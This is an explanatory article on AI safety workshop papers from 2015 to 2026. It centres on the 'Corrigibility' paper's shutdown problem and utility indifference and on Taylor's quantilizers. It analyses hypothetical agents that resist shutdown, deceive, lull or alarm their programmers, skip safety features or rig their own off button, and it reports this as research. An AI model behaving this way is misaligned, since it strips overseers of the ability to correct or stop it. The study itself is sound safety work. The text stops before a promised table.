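# AI safety workshops and papers about idealized agents, 2015 to 2026

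## What is an idealized-agent paper, and what does publishing at a workshop mean?

In AI safety research, an idealized agent is a mathematical model of a decision maker. It usually picks the best available action by a stated rule, and the model ignores the computation this would take. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to define such an agent so that its makers can correct it or switch it off. In "Quantilizers" (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed one that deliberately stops short of picking the best action. Both papers shaped later theory, but neither appeared in the main programme of a conference. They appeared at small workshops attached to the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society.

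### Agents that maximize expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome if the agent takes that action. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o. An expected utility maximizer takes the action with the highest EU.

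Suppose a delivery agent must choose a road. Arriving on time has utility 10, arriving slightly late has utility 8, and sitting in a jam until evening has utility 0. The motorway gives a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of the jam, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The back road always gets the parcel there slightly late, so its expected utility is 8, and the agent takes the motorway. If the designer lowers the utility of the jam from 0 to −20, the motorway's expected utility drops to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and the agent takes the back road.

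Suppose the agent can also break into the traffic-control system and turn every light on the motorway route green, which raises the chance of arriving on time to 99%. The expected utility is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7, higher than for either road without the break-in, so the agent breaks in. The designer left other drivers out of the utility function, so harm to them doesn't affect the agent's choice. Much of safety theory starts from roughly the observation that a maximizer ranks every action open to it, while its designer has usually thought about only some of them.

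Except in very simple cases, no machine could apply the rule in full, because it would need a list of every action and every outcome, and a probability for each pairing. The extreme case is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and no computer can run it, however fast.

Theorists study such agents anyway, mostly because perfect computation rules out one explanation for failure. A real system may do harm because its makers gave it a bad objective, or because it made mistakes pursuing a decent one. If an agent computes perfectly, any failure comes from its objective, its starting beliefs or its decision rule. A proof about the decision rule also applies to every agent that follows it, whatever the hardware or training method, which appeals to people who worry about systems nobody has built yet.

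An obvious objection is that real systems don't follow the rule. A trained neural network has no utility function written down anywhere. A system that only roughly resembles a maximizer might lack the behaviour that a proof depends on, or have faults that the proof leaves out. How far a theorem applies to real machines is a separate question, and the answer probably differs between theorems.

### Conceptual papers

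A conceptual paper contributes a definition, a model, a theorem or an argument, with no experiment or only a toy one. On the question of whether an agent will leave its off switch alone, for example, a conceptual paper might define what it is for an agent to have no incentive to touch the switch, and then prove that a certain class of utility functions cannot produce such an agent. An algorithm paper would offer a training procedure that others can run, with some claim about how well it works. An experimental paper would report how many of a batch of trained agents disable the switch. These categories overlap, since many papers prove a theorem and then illustrate it with a small simulation. Such a paper is still conceptual if readers would lose little without the simulation.

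Reviewers can check a proof and at least examine an experiment closely, but it is harder to judge whether a definition is the right one, because that depends so much on what other people can later do with it. The large conferences' written criteria welcome this sort of work, though reviewers may not apply them that way. AAAI's call for papers for its February 2027 conference lists theoretical and critical contributions alongside algorithmic and empirical ones, and prefers solid technical papers that introduce new problems to papers that make only incremental progress. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for the 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) list missing evaluation among the grounds for a quick rejection, but accept theoretical evaluation where the contribution calls for it.

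### Main track, special track and workshop

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, while researchers in most other fields would send it to a journal. The main track of a conference is its competitively reviewed programme, and its papers appear in the official proceedings. AAAI's reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, and it runs in two phases. For 2027, AAAI (2026) promises three reviewers per paper in the first phase and up to five reviews for papers that pass it. (The call for papers instead lists two human reviews and one AI-generated review for the first phase, and the AI review has no formal role in the decision.) A paper with bad enough early reviews is rejected before its authors can reply. Authors get seven pages for everything except references. They may put proofs in a supplement, but reviewers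 need not read it, which is a problem for a paper that consists mainly of a proof.

IJCAI added its own filter in 2020. Seven to ten senior committee members each spent five to ten minutes on a submission and voted on whether it deserved full review. The organizers' rule of thumb was that a paper should be good enough for ACL, ICCV or ICML, leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and machine learning.

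A special track runs on the same schedule as the main track but has its own review criteria. AAAI has one on AI alignment, the problem of making the goals and actions of AI systems match human values. For the 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) asked reviewers in this track to weigh relevance to alignment, engagement with the field's literature, novelty of method or analysis, and quality of evaluation. Authors had to choose a track at the start because AAAI allowed no transfers between this one and the main track. The keyword list included corrigibility, misspelled as "Corribility". In its 2027 call, AAAI puts more emphasis on work that people can run, and especially encourages open datasets, reproducible code and practical evaluation tools. A special track is close to the main track in prestige, and AAAI published the 2025 alignment papers in their own issue of the official proceedings.

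A workshop is a smaller event, usually a day long, with its own organizers, reviewers and topic. In its current call for workshop proposals, AAAI (2026) describes the purpose as "an informal setting for active exchange among researchers, developers and users", with roughly 25 to 65 participants. It recommends workshops for exploring emerging approaches, for bridging subfields, for "elucidating the results of exploratory research, or for critiquing existing approaches". A decade earlier, Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016) described that year's fifteen workshops in nearly the same sentences in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, and its abstract gives the same range of participants. A paper that proposes a new definition and invites criticism of it fits this description well.

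Workshop organizers pick their own reviewers, so standards vary, but a workshop paper can still get several reviews. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask organizers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to recruit enough reviewers that each paper gets three reviews and nobody reviews more than three papers. AAAI promises main-track papers the same number of reviewers in its opening phase. The larger difference is in how good a paper has to be. AAAI calls its conference "highly selective", while NeurIPS asks workshops to make room for work in progress.

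Hiring and funding committees generally give main-track papers far more weight than workshop papers, and conferences have at times used workshops as an outlet for papers the main track rejected. Wong (2014) posted the call for proposals for AAAI's 2015 workshops to a mailing list. The call, *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a referral process for unsuccessful main-conference papers. Workshops are also numerous, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 for this year alone.

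### What a workshop leaves on record

A venue is archival if its papers count as formally published. This affects where a paper can be submitted next, because conferences' main tracks are for new work. AAAI's submission rules for 2027, for example, exclude any paper that has already appeared in another archival conference or journal, but allow preprints and papers from non-archival workshops. Workshops have handled publication in one of three ways.

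For years AAAI issued workshop papers as technical reports. The corrigibility and quantilizer papers date from this period. AAAI (2015) lists Artificial Intelligence and Ethics among that year's workshop papers, and AAAI (2016) lists AI, Ethics, and Society, whose papers AAAI Press published as technical report WS-16-02. According to the call for submissions for a workshop at the 2017 conference, papers would be free to access through AAAI's digital library.

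It is unclear whether such a report counted as archival. In its 2016 call for papers, IJCAI advised authors to treat anything with an ISBN or ISSN, the standard numbers for books and serials, as a formal publication. It exempted workshops with a limited audience and no published proceedings. An AAAI workshop had a limited audience, but a press published its papers under a report number. The 2015 *POLICY on MULTIPLE and PREVIOUS SUBMISSIONS* of AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, barred papers from any "archival forum", but "archival" can mean more than one thing. When AIIDE, AAAI's conference on AI in games and entertainment, promised in 2016 to archive workshop papers in the digital library, it meant that it would store them, which is not quite the same as formally publishing them.

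Actual practice was probably looser than the strictest reading of the rules. QR-15 was a 2015 workshop on qualitative reasoning that issued its own working papers. Its *Submission Instructions* allowed authors to submit the same paper to AAAI, IJCAI or a journal, because QR-15 was a workshop and not a conference. Still, a cautious author with an AAAI technical report would have extended the paper before submitting it again, or asked the programme chairs. The problem no longer arises in this form, because AAAI has stopped producing the reports and leaves organizers to find their own publisher.

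Workshop papers can be published in CEUR-WS, a free online series of computer-science workshop proceedings hosted at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. CEUR-WS (2019) requires peer review by a programme committee and at least six papers per volume, but it leaves the judgement of scientific quality to the volume's editors. Authors keep their copyright. The CEUR-WS team never edits a paper after official publication (Jeusfeld, 2014, *CEUR-WS.org Core Values*). The series has an ISSN, but its volumes have no ISBN and its papers have no DOI (the permanent identifier that most publishers give an article).

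Because CEUR-WS has an ISSN, a paper published there counts as already published under IJCAI's 2016 rule of thumb. In 2025 and 2026, IJCAI also treated a DOI, ISBN or ISSN as the usual sign of formal proceedings, so an author should not expect to be able to submit the same paper to IJCAI. CEUR-WS itself strongly discourages republishing a paper unchanged, though authors are legally free to do so. It considers it quite usual to extend a workshop paper considerably and submit the result to a journal or major conference, with a reference to the original.

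The remaining arrangement is to have no formal proceedings. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, and organizers decide whether to post the accepted ones on OpenReview, a website that handles submissions and reviews. An author can then submit the same text to the main track at AAAI or IJCAI. AAAI allows a public workshop version with the authors' names on it, but to preserve anonymity, the new submission must not cite or point to that version. However, NeurIPS does not want its workshops to present work that a machine-learning conference has already published.

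Since AAAI stopped publishing technical reports, practice at its workshops has varied. Under the *submission guidelines* of one workshop at the 2026 conference, authors could choose whether their original work appeared in a Springer volume. The *call for papers* of another workshop that year treated all submissions as non-archived. As a result, some "AAAI workshop papers" can still go to a main track unchanged, while others can't.

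### The question in three rival answers

Corrigibility and quantilizers entered the literature through venues of this kind, and so did later conceptual work at workshops attached to AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Workshop status may have held the work back, because fewer researchers read it, reviewers tested it less severely, and authors in the main tracks could ignore it without embarrassment. Or workshops may have helped, because they put unfinished definitions in front of the people most likely to improve them and often left authors free to publish a stronger version elsewhere. The venue may also have made little difference, because interested readers found the papers online anyway and the ideas spread or stalled for unrelated reasons.

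## What did the corrigibility paper show at AAAI in 2015, and who heard it?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named a property they wanted AI systems to have, reduced it to a small mathematical problem about an off switch, and showed that the best solution they knew of doesn't work. Soares presented the paper in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, at a one-day workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics. The workshop was one of sixteen that AAAI ran over two days, on subjects as different as algorithm configuration and transport, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015).

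### Fourteen papers, three about idealized agents

Toby Walsh edited the proceedings of the ethics workshop, which met on 25 January. The computer science bibliography dblp lists fourteen papers in its entry for the workshop (*AAAI Workshop*, 2015). Judging by their titles, most concern machines that people had already built or could soon build. Several deal with robots and other autonomous systems that face ethical conflicts. Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock asked whether a system may lie to persuade someone, and Aaron Hunter wrote about agents that hide information. Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei wrote about teaching AI ethics with science fiction, and Miles Brundage wrote about the future of work and leisure.

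Only three of the papers model an idealized agent: "Corrigibility", one by Bill Hibbard, and one by Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote "Corrigibility". In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard adapted Hutter's equations defining ideal agents to cover agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value. He also proposed a way to avoid a problem Hutter had discussed, that an agent built to maximize reward may corrupt the source of the reward.

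In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that can manipulate the process by which they learn their values. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to several candidate utility functions, but warned that it might be too restrictive, because nobody yet knew of a general agent with the required features. For agents that may change their utility functions more freely, he adapted his 2010 idea of utility indifference. "Corrigibility" tests a variant of the same idea.

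All three papers came from a small group of researchers. Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of future AI systems. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Hibbard listed both MIRI and the University of Wisconsin as affiliations. Kaj Sotala's paper on concept learning and Max Tegmark's on "friendly" AI seem to share the concern with more advanced systems, so perhaps five of the fourteen papers came from people worried about the long term.

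People could read "Corrigibility" without going to the workshop in Austin, because MIRI released it on 18 October 2014. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes it as already accepted to the workshop. That was only four days after the submission deadline in the general timetable that Wong had sent to prospective organizers, which allowed until 14 November to notify authors. The ethics workshop may have set earlier dates, or MIRI may have added the sentence about acceptance later.

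The main conference was harder to get into. Morris, Koenig and colleagues (2015) counted 1,991 submissions and 539 acceptances, or about 27%, in *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. The conference did include speculative work in thirteen "Blue Sky Ideas" talks, which were meant to suggest new directions for research, and the accompanying papers went into the official proceedings. But the talks belonged to a track for established researchers, and three of the four corrigibility authors worked at a small non-profit outside the universities. Neither the corrigibility paper nor MIRI's announcement mentions an attempt to publish it elsewhere, so there is no sign that the main track turned it down.

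The workshop volume also has an ISBN, so under IJCAI's 2016 rule of thumb, the authors might have had trouble submitting the same text to a main track later.

### Why a maximizer resists correction

An agent that maximizes a utility function U won't switch to a different one, U*, just because it learns that its programmers meant to give it U*. The agent ranks every action by U, and a future in which it pursues U* will usually score badly by U, so it has a reason to stop the programmers from making the change. It may also have a reason to deceive them about what it is maximizing. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro had described preserving one's goals as an aim that almost all intelligent agents would share, because it helps to achieve nearly any goal.

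Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least tell someone. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates other agents, so those agents have to be corrigible too. A failure to produce corrigible agents seems to them reason enough to give up on a whole approach.

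They then reject two obvious fixes. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it has something to learn from people. Soares and colleagues grant that such an agent's preferences may appear to change as it learns, but they worry about mistakes in the rule by which it learns. Their example is an agent told to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, whatever that turns out to involve. The programmers assume that they can express dissatisfaction if the agent does something alarming. But the agent has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants give people more internal satisfaction, and it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about what satisfies people, while the programmers' mistake was in the instruction to maximize internal satisfaction, which they had fixed.

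The authors themselves call the example overly simplistic. It shows that uncertainty about utility can fail to make an agent correctable, which is weaker than showing that it always will. (The off-switch game, a later model that did reach a main track, relies on uncertainty of this kind.)

The other fix is to add penalties to the utility function for actions such as deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, or building new agents without buttons. But the original incentive remains. An agent that expects its programmers to replace U with U* still gains if they come to believe they wanted U all along. A penalty for "deception" gives it a reason to look for a way to influence their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues object even if the agent is unlikely to find one, because they think programmers who build a machine that searches for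 ways to harm them have already made an error. They compare the penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster because its heating coil burns the bread.

This argument is an engineering judgement, and the paper does not prove it as a theorem. Guards on dangerous machinery often work, but the argument is more convincing for the kind of agent the paper is concerned with, one that can think of more options than the people who wrote the list of penalties.

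### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues narrowed corrigibility to one form of correction, shutdown, so that they could analyze it mathematically. The shutdown problem is to find a utility function that makes an agent obey a shutdown button without giving it any reason to interfere with the button. They chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that nearly every maximizer has a reason to resist, since a maximizer can usually achieve more if it keeps running. They don't expect anyone to use their formulas to attach literal buttons to real machines.

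Their model has three time steps:

1. The agent takes an action, for instance starting on its work or deceiving its programmers.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action, such as shutting down or carrying on.

For each possible first action, the agent assigns a probability to the programmers then pressing the button. Like an ideal planner, it works backwards: it determines which final action would have the highest utility after it sees whether they pressed the button, then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, given those later choices.

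The programmers have two utility functions to combine. U_N covers normal operation. It is their first attempt to write down what they want, and they don't trust it, which is why they want a button at all. U_S gives high scores for shutting down. (The authors simply assume that somebody can write U_S, and admit that this is unrealistic.) The combined function U should meet five conditions:

1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
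2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximizes U_N.

Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, later gave a shorter version, in which the agent shuts down on command, doesn't try to prevent or cause the command, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version omits the condition about successors, which had caused Soares and colleagues a good deal of trouble.

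The obvious way to combine the two functions is to apply U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. In the simplest case, U_S gives a fixed reward c for shutting down and less for anything else. The size of c makes no difference to the agent's behaviour under U_S alone, but it matters a great deal in the combined function, because the agent's first action affects which function will apply.

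Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and there is a 0.5 chance that somebody will. The agent could instead lull its programmers into trusting it. This takes some effort, so the action is worth only 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Alarming them is also worth 9 but raises the chance to 0.9. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three sizes of the shutdown reward.

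| First action | Expected utility | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c | 7.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Lull the programmers | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Alarm the programmers | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c | 5.4 | 9.9 | 11.7 |

The agent lulls its programmers when the reward c is 5, does its work by default when c is 10, and alarms them when c is 12. Lulling beats the default when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, which holds for c below 7.75. Alarming beats the default when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, which holds for c above 10.25.

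Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper generalize this. Theorem 1 covers any action that scores lower than the default on U_N but makes a press less likely. The agent will prefer that action to the default if the shutdown reward is below a threshold. The threshold is the action's value minus an adjustment, which is the loss in U_N times the chance that the button stays unpressed under the default, divided by the change in that chance. In the example, this is 9 − (1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 covers actions that score lower on U_N but make a press more likely, which the agent will prefer if the shutdown reward is high enough. Here the adjustment is added, so the threshold is 9 + 1.25 = 10.25.

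A reward that is too high can also be dangerous, even though the agent ends up switched off. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't reach its own button might do serious harm on purpose to persuade people to press it.

Neither theorem defines manipulation. An agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible may reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. This action fits the formula in Theorem 1, yet nobody would object to it. Other actions are manipulative but don't fit the formula, which causes problems later in the paper.

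In the simple model, the problem can be solved by setting the shutdown reward equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. That is 10 in the example, and the table shows that the agent then behaves as intended. But the less the agent loses by manipulating people, the more exact the reward has to be. If lulling and alarming were worth 9.9 instead of 9, only rewards between 9.775 and 10.025 would be safe. The right reward also changes while the agent is running. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 1,000 from carrying on, a shutdown reward of 10 is far too low, and the agent has a strong reason to protect itself from the button.

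### Utility indifference

The programmers need a reward that adjusts itself. According to *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong article, the idea goes back to a technical report by Armstrong, which contained the first proposal for solving any technical part of corrigibility. Armstrong added an offset to the shutdown utility, equal to the most utility the agent could expect under its normal function minus the most it could expect under the shutdown function. With this offset, the agent would expect the same utility under either function, as long as it acted optimally.

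Soares and colleagues work with a variation that computes a separate correction for every first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the utility the agent expects from normal operation if it takes action a and nobody presses the button, and the other term is what it expects from U_S if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a). The f(a) term adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing to operate and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

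Suppose shutting down is worth 3 in the example. The correction for the default action is then 10 − 3 = 7, so after a press the agent receives 3 + 7 = 10, the same as it would have received without one. For lulling or alarming the programmers, the correction is 9 − 3 = 6, and the agent receives 9 whether or not the button is pressed. Since the chance of a press no longer affects what the agent receives, it has no reason to try to influence the button.

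"Corrigibility" proves that this holds in general. Because the correction depends only on the first action, it can't affect which final action looks best after a press, so the agent shuts down (Theorem 3). Before the observation, the agent ranks its actions only by the U_N it expects if nobody presses the button, and it won't accept even the smallest loss by that measure to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). In other words, it acts exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain the button will stay unpressed (Theorem 5). The agent meets the first of the five conditions and, on a generous reading, the fifth.

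### How indifference fails

"Corrigibility" devotes much of its second half to what goes wrong. In one example, an agent starting a construction project has to write the software for the heavy machinery. With a little extra time, it could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button.

For example, the project might be worth 10 without this feature and 9.99 with it. After a press, U_S is 3 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going. If the agent leaves the feature out, its correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so after a press it expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. If it includes the feature, its correction is 9.99 − 3 = 6.99, so it expects 3 + 6.99 = 9.99. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, and the machines keep going if somebody presses the button. Raising the penalty to a million would not change this, because the correction would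 rise by the same amount. By Theorem 6, the same is true for any saving, however small, and any damage to the agent's ability to shut down, however large.

Condition 4 therefore fails completely, and Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict with condition 5. A pure U_N maximizer would skip the safety feature to save 0.01, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until somebody presses the button has to skip it too. They add that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure, but that his agents still act as though they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles as a result.

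The other failure involves a coin toss. The agent gets 10 according to U_N if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it can expect 5. It could also build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expectation given no press is 10. By Theorem 4, the agent chooses based on that expectation alone, so it builds the arm.

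The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it still benefits the agent, because a press now brings compensation worth 10 instead of the 0 that tails would have brought. Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only actions that lower the agent's own score, and the arm raises that score.

The same reasoning applies to more harmful cases than the coin and the small arm. Offered a certain 9 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10, the agent would take the gamble and arrange for somebody or something to press the button if it lost, so it would end up switched off 999 times in 1,000. If it couldn't get at the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button. It would also have an incentive to prevent shutdown after good outcomes. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down when it achieved something that U_N rates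 very highly, which is quite plausible given that they don't trust U_N, the agent would have a reason to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues are more hopeful about this failure than about the one with the machinery. They compare the agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to hear one had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory in 1981 for encouraging people to manage the news. An agent that considered what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of looking only at the cases in which nobody does, might not build the arm. Soares and colleagues leave this idea for later work. They see no similar solution for the machinery, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to how indifference works.

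Even a perfect way of combining the functions would leave some questions open. One is how much time and effort an agent should spend making sure it can still be stopped. With no limit, it might use up enormous resources repeatedly checking its own off switch. Another is what counts as shutting down. A program that runs on one computer can save its state and cut the power. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped at once, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

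The paper rules out badly chosen rewards in the simplest model and one form of utility indifference in a slightly richer model, but it doesn't prove that the shutdown problem is insoluble. Its authors only suspect that no simple combination of U_N and U_S will work. They raise the possibility of giving up utility maximization, without knowing what would replace it, and think the eventual theory of corrigibility will quite likely look nothing like theirs. The proofs are easy, mostly a few lines of algebra each. The list of conditions is probably more useful than the theorems, because it is precise enough to show exactly where a proposal fails.

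### How the workshop took it

If the ethics workshop was the usual size, Soares spoke to a few dozen people. In their summary of the conference, Morris and colleagues list the workshop with other events about AI and society, including a debate on autonomous weapons and a tutorial on technological unemployment, but they don't describe any of its papers. The organizers held a second workshop a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) calls the first one successful, but it was written to advertise the second.

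Louise Dennis, a computer scientist from Liverpool, gave a talk at the 2015 AAAI workshop and described the event in a blog post, the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015). Much of what she heard was about the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway train from five people onto one. Speakers asked whether it matters that a computer makes the decision, and whether a computer that only gives advice may lie to the person making it. Michael and Susan Anderson talked about home care, and how serious a patient's failure to take medication has to be before a machine should inform a health professional.

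Dennis and her co-authors, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield, had built on an earlier design of Winfield's, in which a robot may deliberately bump into a person to keep them from falling into a hole. A separate ethical layer filters out any of the robot's options that end with the person in the hole. The Liverpool group gave this layer a simple interface for stating ethical priorities. They then used model checking, a technique for proving that a program has a given property, to prove that the layer filters options as the programmer intended.

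She reported that many of the others preferred systems that calculate a single utility function and take the option with the highest value, which mixes ethical reasoning with all other reasoning. She saw some advantages in this, such as its fit with the Andersons' learning methods. Her example of a drawback, taken from "Corrigibility", was that such a system might, while still in training, avoid situations in which a human trainer would make it choose options it scores lower.

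Her summary of the problem is accurate and clear, but it is all that her post contains about the paper. She didn't mention the shutdown button, the theorems or utility indifference, and she restricted the problem to training, while Soares and colleagues meant it to apply for as long as the agent runs. She also treated it as a weakness of one kind of design, which people could avoid by choosing another. "Corrigibility" comes close to this view when it raises the possibility of abandoning utility maximization. But Soares and colleagues would probably have doubted her alternative, because a filter that blocks unacceptable options closely resembles the extra parts they didn't want on their toaster.

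The Liverpool filter is a working solution with a proof, which the shutdown problem lacked. It works because the robot has few options and no way around the filter. After Dennis's talk, attendees discussed at length whether a separate layer could cope with more complex situations, which is roughly the question the corrigibility paper starts with. From her account, the two groups seem to have had a real disagreement to explore, but she doesn't report any exchange between them.

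One blog post doesn't show what everyone in the room thought, and others in Austin may have taken more from the talk. MIRI's work was also reaching readers in other ways. Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's subscribers that leading AI scientists had signed an open letter calling for research into robust and beneficial AI, that the letter cited several MIRI papers, and that Elon Musk had given $10 million for such research. A year after the workshop, MIRI announced in its *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016) a $75,000 grant from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for work on corrigibility with the well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell and a postdoctoral researcher who had yet to be found. It is unclear whether the Austin talk had anything to do with the grant, since the paper had by then been online for more than a year.

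## What did the quantilizer paper show at AAAI in 2016, and in what company?

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, presented her paper "Quantilizers" at AAAI's second ethics workshop, held on 13 February 2016 at the convention centre in Phoenix, Arizona. A year earlier, Soares and colleagues had raised the possibility of giving up utility maximization but had no replacement, and Taylor proposed one. Her agent ranks actions by expected utility, as a maximizer does, and then picks at random from the best few per cent of what some trusted source, such as a person, might have done. She proved a limit on the expected harm from anything the designer left out of the utility function, and proved that no other rule gets more utility under the same limit.

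### Seven talks, six posters and eleven papers

The morning had seven contributed talks and six posters, according to Albrecht and colleagues. The schedule that the Future of Life Institute posted in January puts Taylor third in a 75-minute opening session, after Benjamin Kuipers on humanlike morality for robots and Joanna Bryson with "Patiency Is Not a Virtue". (A moral patient is a being to whom others can owe moral duties. Albrecht and colleagues misprint the title as "Patience Is Not a Virtue".) Three talks follow the posters in the schedule: Toby Walsh on why the technological singularity may never happen, Miles Brundage on modelling progress in AI, and Roman Yampolskiy on how AI could become dangerous. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman have the last slot, on reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions.

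The proceedings contain eleven papers, which dblp lists with their authors. Five match talks and six match posters. Bryson and Walsh have no paper in the volume. Jason Wilson's poster, scheduled as "Group Optimization", is presumably the paper "Relational Enhancement" by Wilson, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, since the subtitles are nearly identical.

Judging by the titles, only two of the eleven papers are about idealized agents, and both came from MIRI: Taylor's paper and a poster by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares on convergent instrumental goals. The paper by Abel and his co-authors is on a related subject, because a reinforcement learner is also designed to maximize something. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose using stories to teach machines human values, and Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei return with another paper on teaching AI ethics through fiction. The proportion had hardly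 changed since Austin, where three of fourteen papers modelled idealized agents.

Researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute spent the afternoon giving short talks. Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, names eleven speakers, including Soares and Paul Christiano. Most of the work was meant for future systems, but Fuxin Li and Benjamin Rubinstein talked about existing image recognition. Li explained how changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make the software misidentify it.

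The accounts disagree about who sat on the closing panel. Albrecht and colleagues name Stuart Russell, Vincent Conitzer, David Parkes, Percy Liang, Stefano Ermon and Rubinstein, the same six people as the tentative January schedule. Conn, writing four days after the event, also names Conitzer, Ermon and Rubinstein, but instead of Russell, Parkes and Liang she lists Francesca Rossi, Yampolskiy, the MIRI theorist Soares, and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI. She is probably right, because her post includes captioned photographs of the panel, and the magazine probably copied the schedule.

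Walsh's talk caused the most argument. He pointed out that people know more than they used to but find learning a new language as hard as ever, and he saw no reason to expect machines to do better at improving their own ability to learn. Even if they did improve, he thought the gains might shrink with each generation, so that intelligence would level off. Members of the audience objected during the talk and after it. Max Tegmark got a laugh by observing that Walsh's claim that a singularity might not happen was consistent with the audience's claim that it might. During the panel, Judy Goldsmith asked whether an AI should be able to feel pain, which also led to a long discussion.

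Conn doesn't mention Taylor's talk, and Albrecht and colleagues give only its title, so it is hard to tell how the audience responded. The idea had been online for months before the talk. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, dates Taylor's post on the optimality result to 28 September 2015 and her further explanation to 9 January 2016.

### How a quantilizer chooses

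A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q above 0 and at most 1, and a base distribution γ. The base distribution gives each action a probability γ(a), for instance the chance that a person in the agent's position would take it. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn restates Taylor's definition and describes the base distribution as a set of outputs we consider "normal" or "unlikely to lead to doom".

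The rule can be pictured by laying the actions end to end along a line, from the highest expected utility to the lowest. Each action takes up a length equal to its base probability, so the whole line has length 1. The agent picks a random point in the first stretch of length q and takes the action there.

An action entirely within the stretch therefore has probability γ(a)/q, and an action beyond the cut has probability 0. If the cut falls in the middle of an action, only the part before the cut counts. If several actions tie at the cut, the closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

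Taylor's abstract, which MIRI reprinted in its announcement, uses the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the agent has four options:

- It can engineer a crash and profit from it, with utility 100. A human trader would do this with probability 0.0001.
- It can make a clever trade, with utility 12 and base probability 0.04.
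- It can make an ordinary trade, with utility 8 and base probability 0.15.
- It can buy an index fund, with utility 5 and base probability 0.8099.

Suppose also that a crash does damage worth 500, which the designer forgot to include in the utility function. The table shows the probability of each action and the agent's expected outcome for different values of q.

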